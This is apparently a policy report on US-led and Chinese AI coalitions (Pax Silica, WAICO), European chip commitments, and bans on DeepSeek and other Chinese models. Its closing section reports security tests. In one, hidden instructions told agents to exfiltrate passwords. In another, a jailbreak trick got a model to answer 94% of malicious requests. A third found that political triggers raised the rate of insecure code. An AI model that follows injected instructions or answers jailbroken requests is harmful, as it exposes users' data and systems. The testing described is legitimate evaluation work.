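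The definition of infrastructure could cause more trouble in Europe. The Chinese state company COSCO owns a majority of the authority that runs the port of Piraeus, near Athens. If Greece signed, its government would have to decide whether COSCO's ownership amounts to hostile control. The text leaves that judgement to each signatory, so Greece could decide that it does not, but it would then have to defend its decision to the other members.

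The signatories also proposed five working groups, on these subjects:

1. pro-innovation policy frameworks
2. the use of AI in important sectors of the economy
3. cooperation across the AI supply chain
4. safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
5. AI security and resilience

The Pax Silica declaration has no provision for sanctions and no common list of controlled goods. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Some of its language resembles a military alliance's. The signatories affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". Unlike a NATO member under attack, however, a Pax Silica member that loses its supply of gallium has no treaty to invoke and can only ask its partners for help.

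### What Europe promised in August 2025

The EU's most concrete commitment on AI chips is older than Pax Silica. In a joint statement on trade of 21 August 2025, the EU said that it "intends to purchase at least $40 billion" of American AI chips for its computing centres. At around $35,000 for a processor and its share of the server, that would buy about 1.1 million of them:

40,000,000,000 ÷ 35,000 ≈ 1,140,000

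That is close to all the computing power that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, measured in H100s. It would be a large amount for Europe, but the EU can't place the order itself, because private companies run most European data centres and choose which chips to buy. The statement also gives no deadline for the purchases. The promise may have been easy to make, since European operators would probably have spent much of that money on American processors anyway. Nvidia has no European rival in this market.

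The next sentence of the statement could matter more in the long run. In it, the EU says it intends to adopt and keep technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States", so that chips do not leak to "destinations of concern". Unlike the Pax Silica texts, this sets an external standard, American policy, for checking European rules. It also covers future changes to that policy, so when BIS introduced licences in November 2026 for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese-owned companies, American negotiators could argue that Europe should write a similar rule.

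In return, the United States "will endeavor to facilitate" chip exports once the European requirements are in place. This promise had limited value because Washington had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule three months earlier and most European buyers already needed no licence. The Commission would also struggle to meet its commitments without the national licensing authorities.

The December declaration reused some language from the August statement, which had already referred to "complementary actions" against other countries' non-market policies. The American promise on chips in the August statement also used the verb "endeavor", which appears in the declaration's clause on access. Germany and the Netherlands therefore signed up in June 2026 to several ideas that the Commission had accepted for the whole EU ten months earlier.

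The United States has also signed technology prosperity deals with individual countries, including the United Kingdom in September 2025 and Japan and South Korea in October 2025. These memorandums cover joint work in AI, quantum computing and other fields, and they are not binding either. The Japanese and South Korean deals include support for AI exports and for enforcing controls on sensitive technology.

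The British deal shows how easily such texts lose their effect. In December 2025, less than three months after signing it, the United States suspended work on it over disputes on other trade matters, such as food standards. The United Kingdom had no treaty right to the promised cooperation. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration the same month.

### Packages of American AI

The American AI Exports Program, which the White House announced in July 2025, is the part of this diplomacy most directly concerned with sales. It asks groups of companies to put together complete packages that a foreign government or business could buy. Each package must include chips and other infrastructure, data pipelines, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. The Commerce Department can then help the chosen groups with finance, preferential export licensing and introductions to foreign governments.

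The terms heavily favour American suppliers, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi. At least 51% of the hardware's value should be US-made, and the models should come from companies under majority American ownership and control. No group may include Chinese companies or Chinese open-weight models. A foreign "national champion" can sometimes replace the American lead supplier, but only in its home market. The French developer Mistral, for example, could supply the models for a package sold in France, with American companies providing most of the rest, but it could not use this exemption to be the lead model supplier in Germany.

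It is unclear how a package built on Nvidia's processors would meet the 51% requirement, because the processors come from Taiwan and most of the memory from South Korea. Officials would have to count design work as American value or make exceptions. They have wide discretion to do either, since GPPi finds no clear criteria or scoring system behind the department's decisions.

Companies submitted 78 applications to the programme between April and June 2026. Officials said this was more than they had expected, while former Commerce Department staff had expected far more. GPPi offers two interpretations of the programme. The administration may have no settled plan and be leaving industry to provide one, in which case it could end up claiming credit for sales that would have happened anyway. Or the programme may be a deliberate attempt to tie other countries to American technology by offering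 export-restricted chips or models only to those who buy the whole package. GPPi suspects that both are partly true.

So far the evidence fits the first interpretation better. A deliberate instrument of pressure would presumably name its target countries, and the call for proposals named none. But the November rule on chip exports makes the second interpretation more plausible than it was when GPPi wrote in August. GPPi expects much of the effort to go to large contested markets such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. The rule covers exports to Brazil and Indonesia but largely exempts companies headquartered in the United States. This helps to sell the packages, whether or not anyone planned it, because a Brazilian company that wants to build its own data centre may now have to wait for BIS approval, while an American provider can offer it a finished service.

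GPPi does not think Europe is the main target. Some European companies hope to benefit, and Nokia, Ericsson, Schneider Electric, SAP and Siemens showed interest when the Commerce Department asked for comments. These companies make network equipment, power systems and business software that could go into an American-led package for a third country. Mistral and European cloud companies have less to gain because they compete directly with the American firms at the centre of each package.

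### Money announced and money spent

On 26 March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure. It hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. The department needed Congress to provide the money, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found no public records showing that the government had spent any of it. Even the full sum would be modest for this industry, in which one of ASML's newest EUV machines costs more than $250 million.

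A cargo scheme in Panama is somewhat further along. At the June summit, Helberg presented Pax Pass, a platform for companies from partner countries that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. Software would check the cargo and estimate the risk, and approved shipments would clear customs faster. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) lists $50 million of American assistance among the summit's results.

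On 12 August the State Department invited bids for what appears to be the same project, now called the Silicon Highway. It offered up to $50 million and gave bidders eight days. The official listing showed total funding of zero, which may be a clerical error. By 17 November Bureaucracy Times had found no evidence that the department had chosen a contractor or that the system had started operating. The $50 million is probably the same money announced in June, so adding the two announcements together risks counting it twice.

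If the scheme starts, it could affect trade more than any of the declarations. Trusted shippers would have an advantage because their goods would clear customs faster, and someone would have to decide which companies qualify. The published documents leave open how an excluded company could appeal or correct an error in its data. Panama's customs law would still govern the final decision on each shipment.

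Some projects depend less on American aid. Perez, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, quotes Helberg as saying that the United States had signed minerals agreements with more than a dozen countries through Pax Silica. A proposed industrial hub in the Philippines, with AI data centres, has met strong local opposition. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports that the hub would be about the size of 3,000 football fields and that tens of thousands of people have protested against it.

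### Can non-binding pacts change what governments do?

According to Bean, critics usually say that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. They argue that governments sign because doing so requires nothing of them and pleases Washington, and that the texts show China that the United States has friends.

Singapore's experience supports the critics. It was a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day BIS filed the rule requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore. The timing suggests that the United States had not "endeavored" to give its partners access to the full stack. The rule may well be justified, given how many restricted chips have passed through South-East Asia, but Singapore's signatures evidently did not exempt it. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates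 and Qatar, which are also members of Pax Silica, need licences too.

The Netherlands has had a similar experience. After it signed Pax Silica in June, the Dutch government still did not stop ASML from servicing Chinese factories, and Congress continued to target the company. The Dutch trade minister had to fly to Washington in December to argue against the MATCH Act because allies do not yet settle such disputes through Pax Silica.

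The pacts are non-binding, but political agreements can still produce strict export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement is not a treaty, yet for decades the EU copied its lists into binding law. An unpublished understanding with the United States in January 2023 led Japan and the Netherlands to require export licenses for chipmaking machines within eight months.

The members of those two agreements had settled which machines, materials or software they meant, in enough detail for a customs officer to apply. The Pax Silica texts still lack that detail. The 2023 understanding also involved only two allied governments, each with a few identifiable companies to regulate. Pax Silica has some two dozen members, from Kazakhstan to Costa Rica, and many of them make no equipment that anyone wants to control. A detailed list would be harder to agree on in such a large group, and probably not worth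 much effort outside the few members that make chips or chipmaking machines.

If one of the working groups produced a shared list of sensitive technologies, or a standard for checking where chips are, national authorities could write it into their licences without a new treaty. G42, the Emirati company that received permission to buy American chips in 2025, has already proposed a system that continuously tracks the location and use of the chips in its data centres. According to Middle East AI News, it offers the system as a model for other Pax Silica countries. A small group of members could adopt such a standard first, and Washington could then make it a condition of licences for everyone else, which would oblige buyers to comply even though no declaration did.

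The pacts could influence purchases in much the same way. A ministry that chooses a cheaper system based on a Chinese open-weight model over an American package breaks no promise, but officials may expect the choice to affect their next chip licence or trade negotiation. Stanciuc describes a draft letter from August in which the United States would tell signatories that they cannot also join China's rival framework for AI. GPPi notes that the United States had mixed success with a similar effort, the Clean Network initiative, which urged allies to keep Chinese equipment out of their 5G networks.

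## Must allies choose between the American and Chinese AI coalitions?

No international rule stops a country from joining both Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026, and Kazakhstan has signed up to both. In August the US State Department drafted a letter that would have ruled this out, but it is unclear whether the department sent it. No EU member state has joined WAICO, so the European debate is about how closely to align with Washington. The EU signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June despite French misgivings, but it was absent when ten governments signed a broader text in November.

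### What China offers through WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

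The fullest list of WAICO members is in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. It has 16 countries in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The European members are Belarus and two candidates for EU membership, Georgia and Serbia. A Chinese government-linked centre estimates that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's population, but their national populations add up to about 40%, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

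WAICO has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica because its founding agreement is a treaty that governments have to ratify. A council of members makes decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. But the organisation is still taking shape. Xinhua reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said on 9 November that China had become the first country to ratify the agreement and that WAICO now had 38 founding members.

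The agreement describes WAICO's purpose as making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Its tasks are to train people, match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as a push to shape the rules from outside the UN system, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and spoke warmly of the organization. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

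President Xi Jinping's most concrete offer at the launch was 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Even if every place went to China's 37 fellow members, each would get only about 27 a year. Membership also brings no privileged access to Chinese models, since anyone can already download the open-weight ones.

China may benefit more in the longer term, because officials who learn on Chinese systems may later buy those systems and write national rules that suit them. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and asks whether WAICO's members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

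### The draft letter of August 2026

Citing a US official and an internal document, Reuters reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, the American-led text on pro-growth regulation from June. The draft described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment, "not merely a membership subscription", and added that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*).

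The letter says that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones, according to *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that quotes the Reuters report at length. The letter does not name China or WAICO, but the US official told Reuters that its message was "you can't have it both ways".

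The passages of the plan that Reuters quoted concern only membership. Under them, a government could stay in Pax Silica while its ministries ran a Chinese open-weight model, as long as it did not join WAICO. Some coverage made the plan sound like a ban on Chinese AI. GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), for example, presents it as a choice between American and Chinese technology. Washington does exclude Chinese models from the packages it promotes through the American AI Exports Program, but that limits what sellers offer in the packages and does not stop buyers from using other models as well.

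The penalty would be exclusion from the American coalition. Formally, an excluded government would lose little, because the declaration does not guarantee anyone chips, models or money, though Stanciuc mentions access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects as a benefit of membership. The government would probably worry more about its next application for a chip licence, which American officials can refuse or delay without citing Pax Silica. At least ten of the 35 recipients of the threat had signed only the AI Opportunity Statement, so they had no Pax Silica membership to lose.

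The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department would send it or whether the wording would change first. The department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents".

### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan was the reason for the letter. In June it became the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica, and the State Department celebrated its accession. Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that advanced chips require, and the United States wants a supply that does not depend on China. About three weeks after joining, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev also attended the conference and said that WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI.

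States can legally join both Pax Silica and WAICO, because the Pax Silica Declaration has no exclusivity clause and WAICO is open to any state. Kazakhstan also has reasons to join both. It has a long border with China, but it wants American investment in its mines and needs an American licence to import the best AI chips. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan from Pax Silica, it would lose influence over the minerals that made the country attractive, but doing nothing would show other members that they could join both too.

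The letter seems to have had no public effect so far. WAICO's membership has grown since the leak, and there is no sign that Kazakhstan has left either group. But the letter may have discouraged other countries from joining WAICO. Stanciuc reports that Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both groups, and a government that was considering WAICO in August could have quietly dropped the idea.

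A strict rule would be most awkward in the countries that Washington still hopes to win over. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, where GPPi expects the American AI Exports Program to focus, are all founding members of WAICO. If they had to leave it before joining Pax Silica, some would probably stay in WAICO. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but doubts that Washington should force the choice. He asks why a government would bet on President Trump's policies when they may not last.

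China has responded by presenting itself as the open side. Guo said in November that China would welcome more members. In Qi and Yin, Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies accuses Washington of "drawing a digital curtain" across the world market, and Hu Qimu, another Chinese analyst, warns that a split would raise supply-chain costs. After the November signing, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) described the ten signatories as a small, exclusive circle.

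WAICO is more open than the draft letter's proposal, since China does not ask members to stay out of Pax Silica. But China gives up little by allowing dual membership, and Kazakhstan, which belongs to both, gives it a friendly member inside the American group. When China can withhold something scarce, it behaves much like the United States. In October 2025, for example, it banned exports of Nexperia's chips, which affected European carmakers.

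### Why the EU signed in June

On 27 March 2026 the European Commission failed to get the member states' permission to negotiate the EU's entry into Pax Silica. The proposal had broad support, but France would have voted against it, and the governments postponed the decision, according to Paulic's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission*. France feared the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests. It also objected to the US-centred governance structure and saw a risk of technological dominance.

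Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reports that France then sharpened its criticism, calling the initiative an attempt to colonise Europe. France also thought that it contradicted the EU's plans for technological sovereignty, which aim to reduce dependence on American as well as Chinese suppliers. The French had some reason for suspicion. Decode39's *Why Europe is joining Pax Silica* notes that Washington increasingly described the initiative as also covering export controls and technological standards, which goes well beyond securing supplies of minerals and chips.

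By the beginning of June, Greece, Finland and Sweden had joined the American coalition individually, and the longer the EU delayed, the more the United States could deal with European governments one at a time. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted the EU to join and show a united front. The Commission argued that membership would help it coordinate with like-minded partners and create openings for European companies. France was also worried about division, but asked for stronger guarantees of European unity before the EU signed.

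The Commission gave the governments a written statement, which Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* describes. Its main assurances were these:

- The Commission would keep the governments informed and seek their guidance on future meetings and on any change in the substance of the initiative.
- Export controls and the screening of foreign investments would continue under existing EU law, with the same division of powers between Brussels and the capitals.
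- The declaration would leave the EU's regulatory autonomy intact.
- Pax Silica would complement the G7's work on minerals, digital policy and economic security. The Commission had explicit commitments on this.
- The EU was joining on the understanding that its trade statement with Washington of August 2025 guaranteed it access to advanced chips. The Commission would ask the United States to confirm that there would be no export restrictions.

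The first three assurances are fairly solid because the EU can enforce them on itself. The one on chips is much weaker because the August statement included only a promise to try to facilitate exports. The French pressure gave the governments more control over the Commission but could not extend that control to American export policy.

The ministers were due to approve the signature on 8 June. By mid-June the Trump administration had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, and European officials arrived at the G7's AI summit talking about an American "kill switch" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). The Commission signed anyway in the last week of June. Refusing would not have given Europeans a better claim to the models, so signing was less inconsistent than it looks. But the decision suggests that the Commission did not expect the signature to protect Europeans from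 another cut-off.

### Why the EU was missing in November

The United Kingdom was the only European government among the ten that signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to follow but apparently had not done so by 25 November, when Science and Technology Daily still reported only ten signatories.

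Neither the Commission nor Washington appears to have given an official reason. Three days before the signing, Euronews reported that the United States wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact, and that EU countries had raised three objections.

One objection was that the definitions were vague, relying on terms such as "undue economic leverage". No American reply has become public. An annex listing the goods would meet the objection, but would take much longer to negotiate. Vague terms also help a reluctant signatory, because it is hard to show that a government has broken an undefined promise. The danger for Europe is that the largest member would have the most influence over how the terms are interpreted, and could cite them whenever it wanted a European government to block a sale or an investment.

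The objection to the word "superintelligence" has some merit. In most writing on AI, the word means a system much more capable than humans in nearly every field, but Washington has been urging its partners to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot*, argues that if every AI system already counts as superintelligent, the word can no longer mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks. Washington's usage also fits badly with the EU's AI Act, which places duties on "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models".

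President Trump's executive order of 29 September justifies the new name "Super Intelligence" on the grounds that frontier systems do far more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence. But it defines the term as whatever "artificial intelligence" already covered, so the new name does not change the scope of American law. The EU could have signed with a footnote repeating that definition. Other bodies have avoided the term. The chair of the International Monetary Fund's steering committee wrote of "advanced intelligence technologies" in October, which satisfied Washington or at least avoided an argument.

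The concern about regulatory autonomy is the most important of the three. American officials could use the proposed working group on pro-innovation policy frameworks to argue against parts of the AI Act every few months. In June, after consulting the State Department, the Commission told the member states that the original declaration would not interfere with EU decisions. It is unclear whether Washington offered the same assurance for the new text.

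EU procedure probably also played a part. In June the Commission had promised to consult the governments on any change to the initiative's substance, and a wider economic security pact is clearly such a change. The first declaration had taken more than two months of talks after France's objection in March. With objections still unresolved on 12 November, the Commission could hardly have had a mandate by the 15th. But this does not explain why Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands stayed away, since all three had signed the first declaration in their own names. They either shared the objections or preferred to wait for the rest of the EU, as France had wanted all along.

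The United Kingdom had no such procedure to follow and no AI Act to defend. It signed even though Washington had suspended their bilateral technology deal less than a year earlier.

### Does mutual dependence protect an ally?

The best case for alignment rests on mutual dependence rather than American goodwill. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, an essay from the initiative's first weeks, Leicht argues that shared values have become a poor basis for alliances because elections can change them quickly, while countries' need for each other's products lasts longer. If American AI companies cannot do without a country's machines, minerals or components, any administration that cut that country off would hurt those companies. Leicht therefore advises allies to get better at what they already make and trade it for access to American AI, which would be cheaper than trying to build their own frontier models.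 Germany, for example, could supply industrial components.

ASML's monopoly evidently did not protect the Dutch, although by this reasoning they should be the safest ally, since no American company can replace ASML. The June suspension applied to Dutch users too, and Congress is still considering a law that would override Dutch export policy. The Dutch government may never have threatened to use the monopoly, and such a threat would hardly be credible, since carrying it out would hurt ASML and Europe.

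China's experience supports Leicht better. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and within three weeks Washington had suspended the Entity List's affiliates rule as part of the trade truce. Dependence on Chinese rare earths did restrain the United States in that case. But China had shown it was willing to stop supplies and accept the consequences, and few allied governments would do that to the country that guarantees their defence.

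A cut-off also does the United States some harm. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recounts that in June, Anthropic switched the models off for Americans as well because it could not check its users' nationalities in real time. That was a strong reason to end the suspension soon, but it does not give allies lasting protection, because a company that builds a working nationality check could shut out only foreigners next time.

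The case for keeping a distance starts from how unequal the dependence is. Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) notes that the EU still lacks the chips, infrastructure and homegrown models to compete with either bloc. Europe's importance as a customer does not make up for this. The $40 billion of American AI chips that the EU intends to buy is less than a third of the $130 billion in revenue that Nvidia expects in a single quarter:

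40 ÷ 130 ≈ 0.31, or about four weeks of sales

Nvidia could probably find other buyers for most of the chips. Cutoffs also take effect at different speeds, because providers can shut off hosted models within minutes, while ASML machines already installed keep running.

The balance could also shift further against the allies. Leicht worries that the United States is trying to build at home the same capabilities it wants from its partners. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, partly because of American pressure. If ASML shared enough knowledge for American companies to make its most advanced machines, the Netherlands would have given up the expertise that makes it valuable to the United States. Allies that suspect they are being replaced will hesitate to invest in new capacity, and the mutual dependence Leicht hopes for will not develop.

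All this is a good reason not to rely on Pax Silica, but a weaker reason not to sign it. France has never signed the declaration in its own name, and its companies still rent American cloud services and buy Nvidia's chips. French users lost access to Anthropic's models in June, as did users in Finland and Sweden, which had both signed. Refusing to sign protects only a country's formal sovereignty, which Brookings warns it can keep while losing practical control of the systems it runs on.

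Joining American initiatives also gives allies little say over the rules. The United Arab Emirates has joined every initiative on offer, but in July Omran Sharaf, one of its assistant foreign ministers, still had to ask for trusted partners to be "included in the process" of controlling AI technology rather than have rules imposed on them (Axios). The American chip rule of November 2026 put Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, on the same licensing list as three WAICO members, but left France and Germany off.

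## How are Chinese AI models restricted, and what can a restriction reach?

Most restrictions on Chinese AI models bar officials from using the app or online service of one company, DeepSeek of Hangzhou. They leave private companies free to use the same models, and they rarely cover the weights, which anyone can download and run without sending data to China. The United States went further in October 2026, when it published an order requiring civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products that rely on its models.

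These are procurement bans, which limit what a government buys and uses. A market ban would forbid sales to everyone in a country. Data-protection authorities in Italy and Germany have come closest to a market ban by acting against DeepSeek's app, but neither stopped companies from running DeepSeek's weights on their own servers.

### The app, the service, the weights and the products

A government that wants to restrict a Chinese model can aim at four different things, and the risks differ for each.

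| Target | Main risks | How well a ban works |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's app | Prompts and personal data go to China | Well on devices that an employer manages, poorly on private phones |
| The developer's hosted service | The same, and the developer can change or withdraw the model | Fairly well, unless a middleman forwards the requests |
| Downloaded weights | Censorship and hidden flaws | Well inside one organisation, hardly at all among the public |
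| Products built on the weights | The same, but the buyer may not know that the model is there | Only if suppliers know and disclose what they used |

A file of model weights does not send data anywhere by itself. Separate software, usually from another developer, uses the numbers in it to calculate answers. If a hospital runs DeepSeek's weights on a server with no internet connection, no prompt can reach China. Some older file formats could carry executable code, including malware, but the format most developers now use holds only numbers.

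A model's answers still depend on how its developer trained it. A model trained in Hangzhou to avoid discussing Tiananmen Square will also avoid it when used in a European hospital. The new owner can train the model further, which may remove this behavior or only hide it. The owner can then sell the retrained model under a new name, and customers will find it hard to tell where it came from.

### The American order on DeepSeek

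The order is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which created a council to investigate suppliers that might endanger national security. If the council recommends an exclusion, the Department of Homeland Security can impose it on civilian agencies, the Pentagon on defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence on intelligence agencies, according to the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts (2025). The first order under the act, in September 2025, targeted the Swiss software maker Acronis. It applied to intelligence work and included no justification, according to Mondaq.

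The order on DeepSeek does give reasons. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that it is dated 24 July, though the government did not publish it until 20 October. Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates at once, and must remove existing DeepSeek products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order exempts national security systems, but a December 2025 law had already restricted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

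Most of the stated reasons concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the security services wide access to them, and officials might type sensitive material into the app. None of this applies to weights on an American server. Homeland Security adds that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which would also justify removing local copies. But the security research it cites for this found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, so banning local copies is the least well-supported part of the ban.

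An agency that cannot do without a product has 60 days from the order to ask CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, for an exception. If the 60 days are counted from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. Bot Mutiny notes that the published notice doesn't explain how to count the days.

American states had acted much earlier. In the weeks after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state devices. One of these orders also covers contractors' use of state equipment and anyone who connects to a state wireless network (Inside Global Tech, 2025). Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas proposed banning other Chinese models too.

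A Senate bill would make executive agencies remove DeepSeek's app and any successor app released by its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley proposed in January 2025 would have gone further by banning imports of Chinese AI technology, with prison terms for deliberate violations. It could have made an ordinary download a crime.

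House committees have pressured private companies over their use of Chinese models without any ban. In April 2026 they questioned Airbnb, whose customer service uses Alibaba's Qwen, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, which had built a model on Moonshot's Kimi. They wrote to the delivery company DoorDash in July. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) recounts that in September the government's own Federal Register withdrew a search tool on the same day that internet users pointed out it was based on Qwen, a month before it published the DeepSeek order.

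### Bans in Europe, Asia and Australia

Italy's data-protection authority acted first in Europe. In January 2025 it asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before, but delisting an app does not delete it from phones that already have it.

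In June 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Kamp had concluded that DeepSeek was sending Germans' data to China without the safeguards that EU law requires. The act obliges the two American companies to examine such a report but lets them decide whether to remove the app.

The Czech government instead used security law to ban DeepSeek's products from public administration in July 2025, after a warning from the national cybersecurity agency. The warning exempted open-weight models that run locally and have no contact with DeepSeek's servers. Czech officials can therefore use a model that American officials have to remove, even though both governments worry about the same Chinese laws.

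Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government systems within days of each other in early 2025, citing security. India's finance ministry told its staff not to use DeepSeek or ChatGPT on office computers because confidential documents could leak through either. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of DeepSeek suspended that February and found that DeepSeek had passed users' prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance without consent. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek changed its practices.

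The Korean case shows how data-protection law differs from security law. A Chinese company can satisfy a data-protection authority by storing data elsewhere or asking for consent, but it can do little about a security ban, because it cannot stop being subject to Chinese law.

### European companies and institutions run the models themselves

None of these measures has kept Chinese models out of Europe, and European companies now sell access to the models. Mendès France lists several hosts, including OVHcloud and Scaleway in France, IONOS and Deutsche Telekom in Germany, and Regolo in Italy. Another French host, Cloud Temple, holds the French government's strictest security label for cloud services. The University of Göttingen's computing centre offers researchers and students DeepSeek and six versions of Qwen.

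Large manufacturers use Chinese models too. At a Paris technology fair in June 2026, executives of Siemens, Renault, Orange and the software company ChapsVision said they combined American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one supplier. Siemens named DeepSeek and Qwen, as well as a model from Nvidia, according to *美国对人工智能的限制促使欧洲企业分散风险* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The fair came just after Washington had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, which made the advantage of a second supplier obvious.

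EU institutions are more cautious. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) is studying others alongside American and European systems. It runs them on its own secure computers and did not ask the Chinese developers for permission, which it would have needed for a closed model. The Commission has no plans to use the Chinese models in daily work.

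Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models. Startup Fortune reports that the London-based bank Revolut says self-hosted open models save it 90% of its coding costs, and Mendès France identifies the model as Z.ai's GLM. A large German technology company has dropped France's Mistral for Chinese models, according to a Politico report that Stanciuc cites. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers switch easily between models, Chinese models have accounted for more than 30% of American companies' usage every week since early February 2026, with a weekly high of 46%. Zhang (2026) cites these figures from CNBC in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*.

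OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. They measure use in tokens, the word fragments that models process and produce, so cheap models have a larger share than they would if measured by spending. The figures also leave out purchases made directly from developers or through cloud providers, which is how large companies tend to buy American models.

A low price per token doesn't always make a task cheap, because some models need many more tokens to finish it. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, compared costs across 13 benchmarks and found that a small OpenAI model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best model for 35% less. Companies that run a model's weights on their own hardware pay for chips and electricity instead of paying per token, whoever made the model.

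### What security tests have found

CAISI also tested security, running downloaded weights on its own servers, which excluded any effect of DeepSeek's app or Chinese data centres. In one experiment, it gave each model control of a simulated computer account and hid hostile instructions, such as an order to send out users' passwords, in the material the model had to read. Agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 followed such instructions 12 times as often, on average, as those based on leading American models. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safety training, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

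CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls and has an interest in results that make DeepSeek look bad, but the differences are too large to dismiss for that reason. The results are also more than a year old, and DeepSeek has since replaced the model. The hijacking result is more relevant to companies than the one on malicious requests, which usually have to come from a firm's own users. Any firm that lets a model read incoming email is exposed to hijacking, wherever its server is.

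The American security company CrowdStrike asked the downloaded R1 model to write programs, with and without politically sensitive details that were irrelevant to the task. Without them, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt described the customer as an industrial operator in Tibet, the share rose to 27%. CrowdStrike thought that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line might have accidentally caused the increase, and did not conclude that anyone had planted it.

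For a buyer in Portugal who never mentions Tibet, the 19% baseline matters more than the eight extra points. Programmers need to review the code and run the usual security checks with or without the trigger. The finding still shows that a political rule can affect nonpolitical work, and that moving the weights to Europe does not remove the effect.

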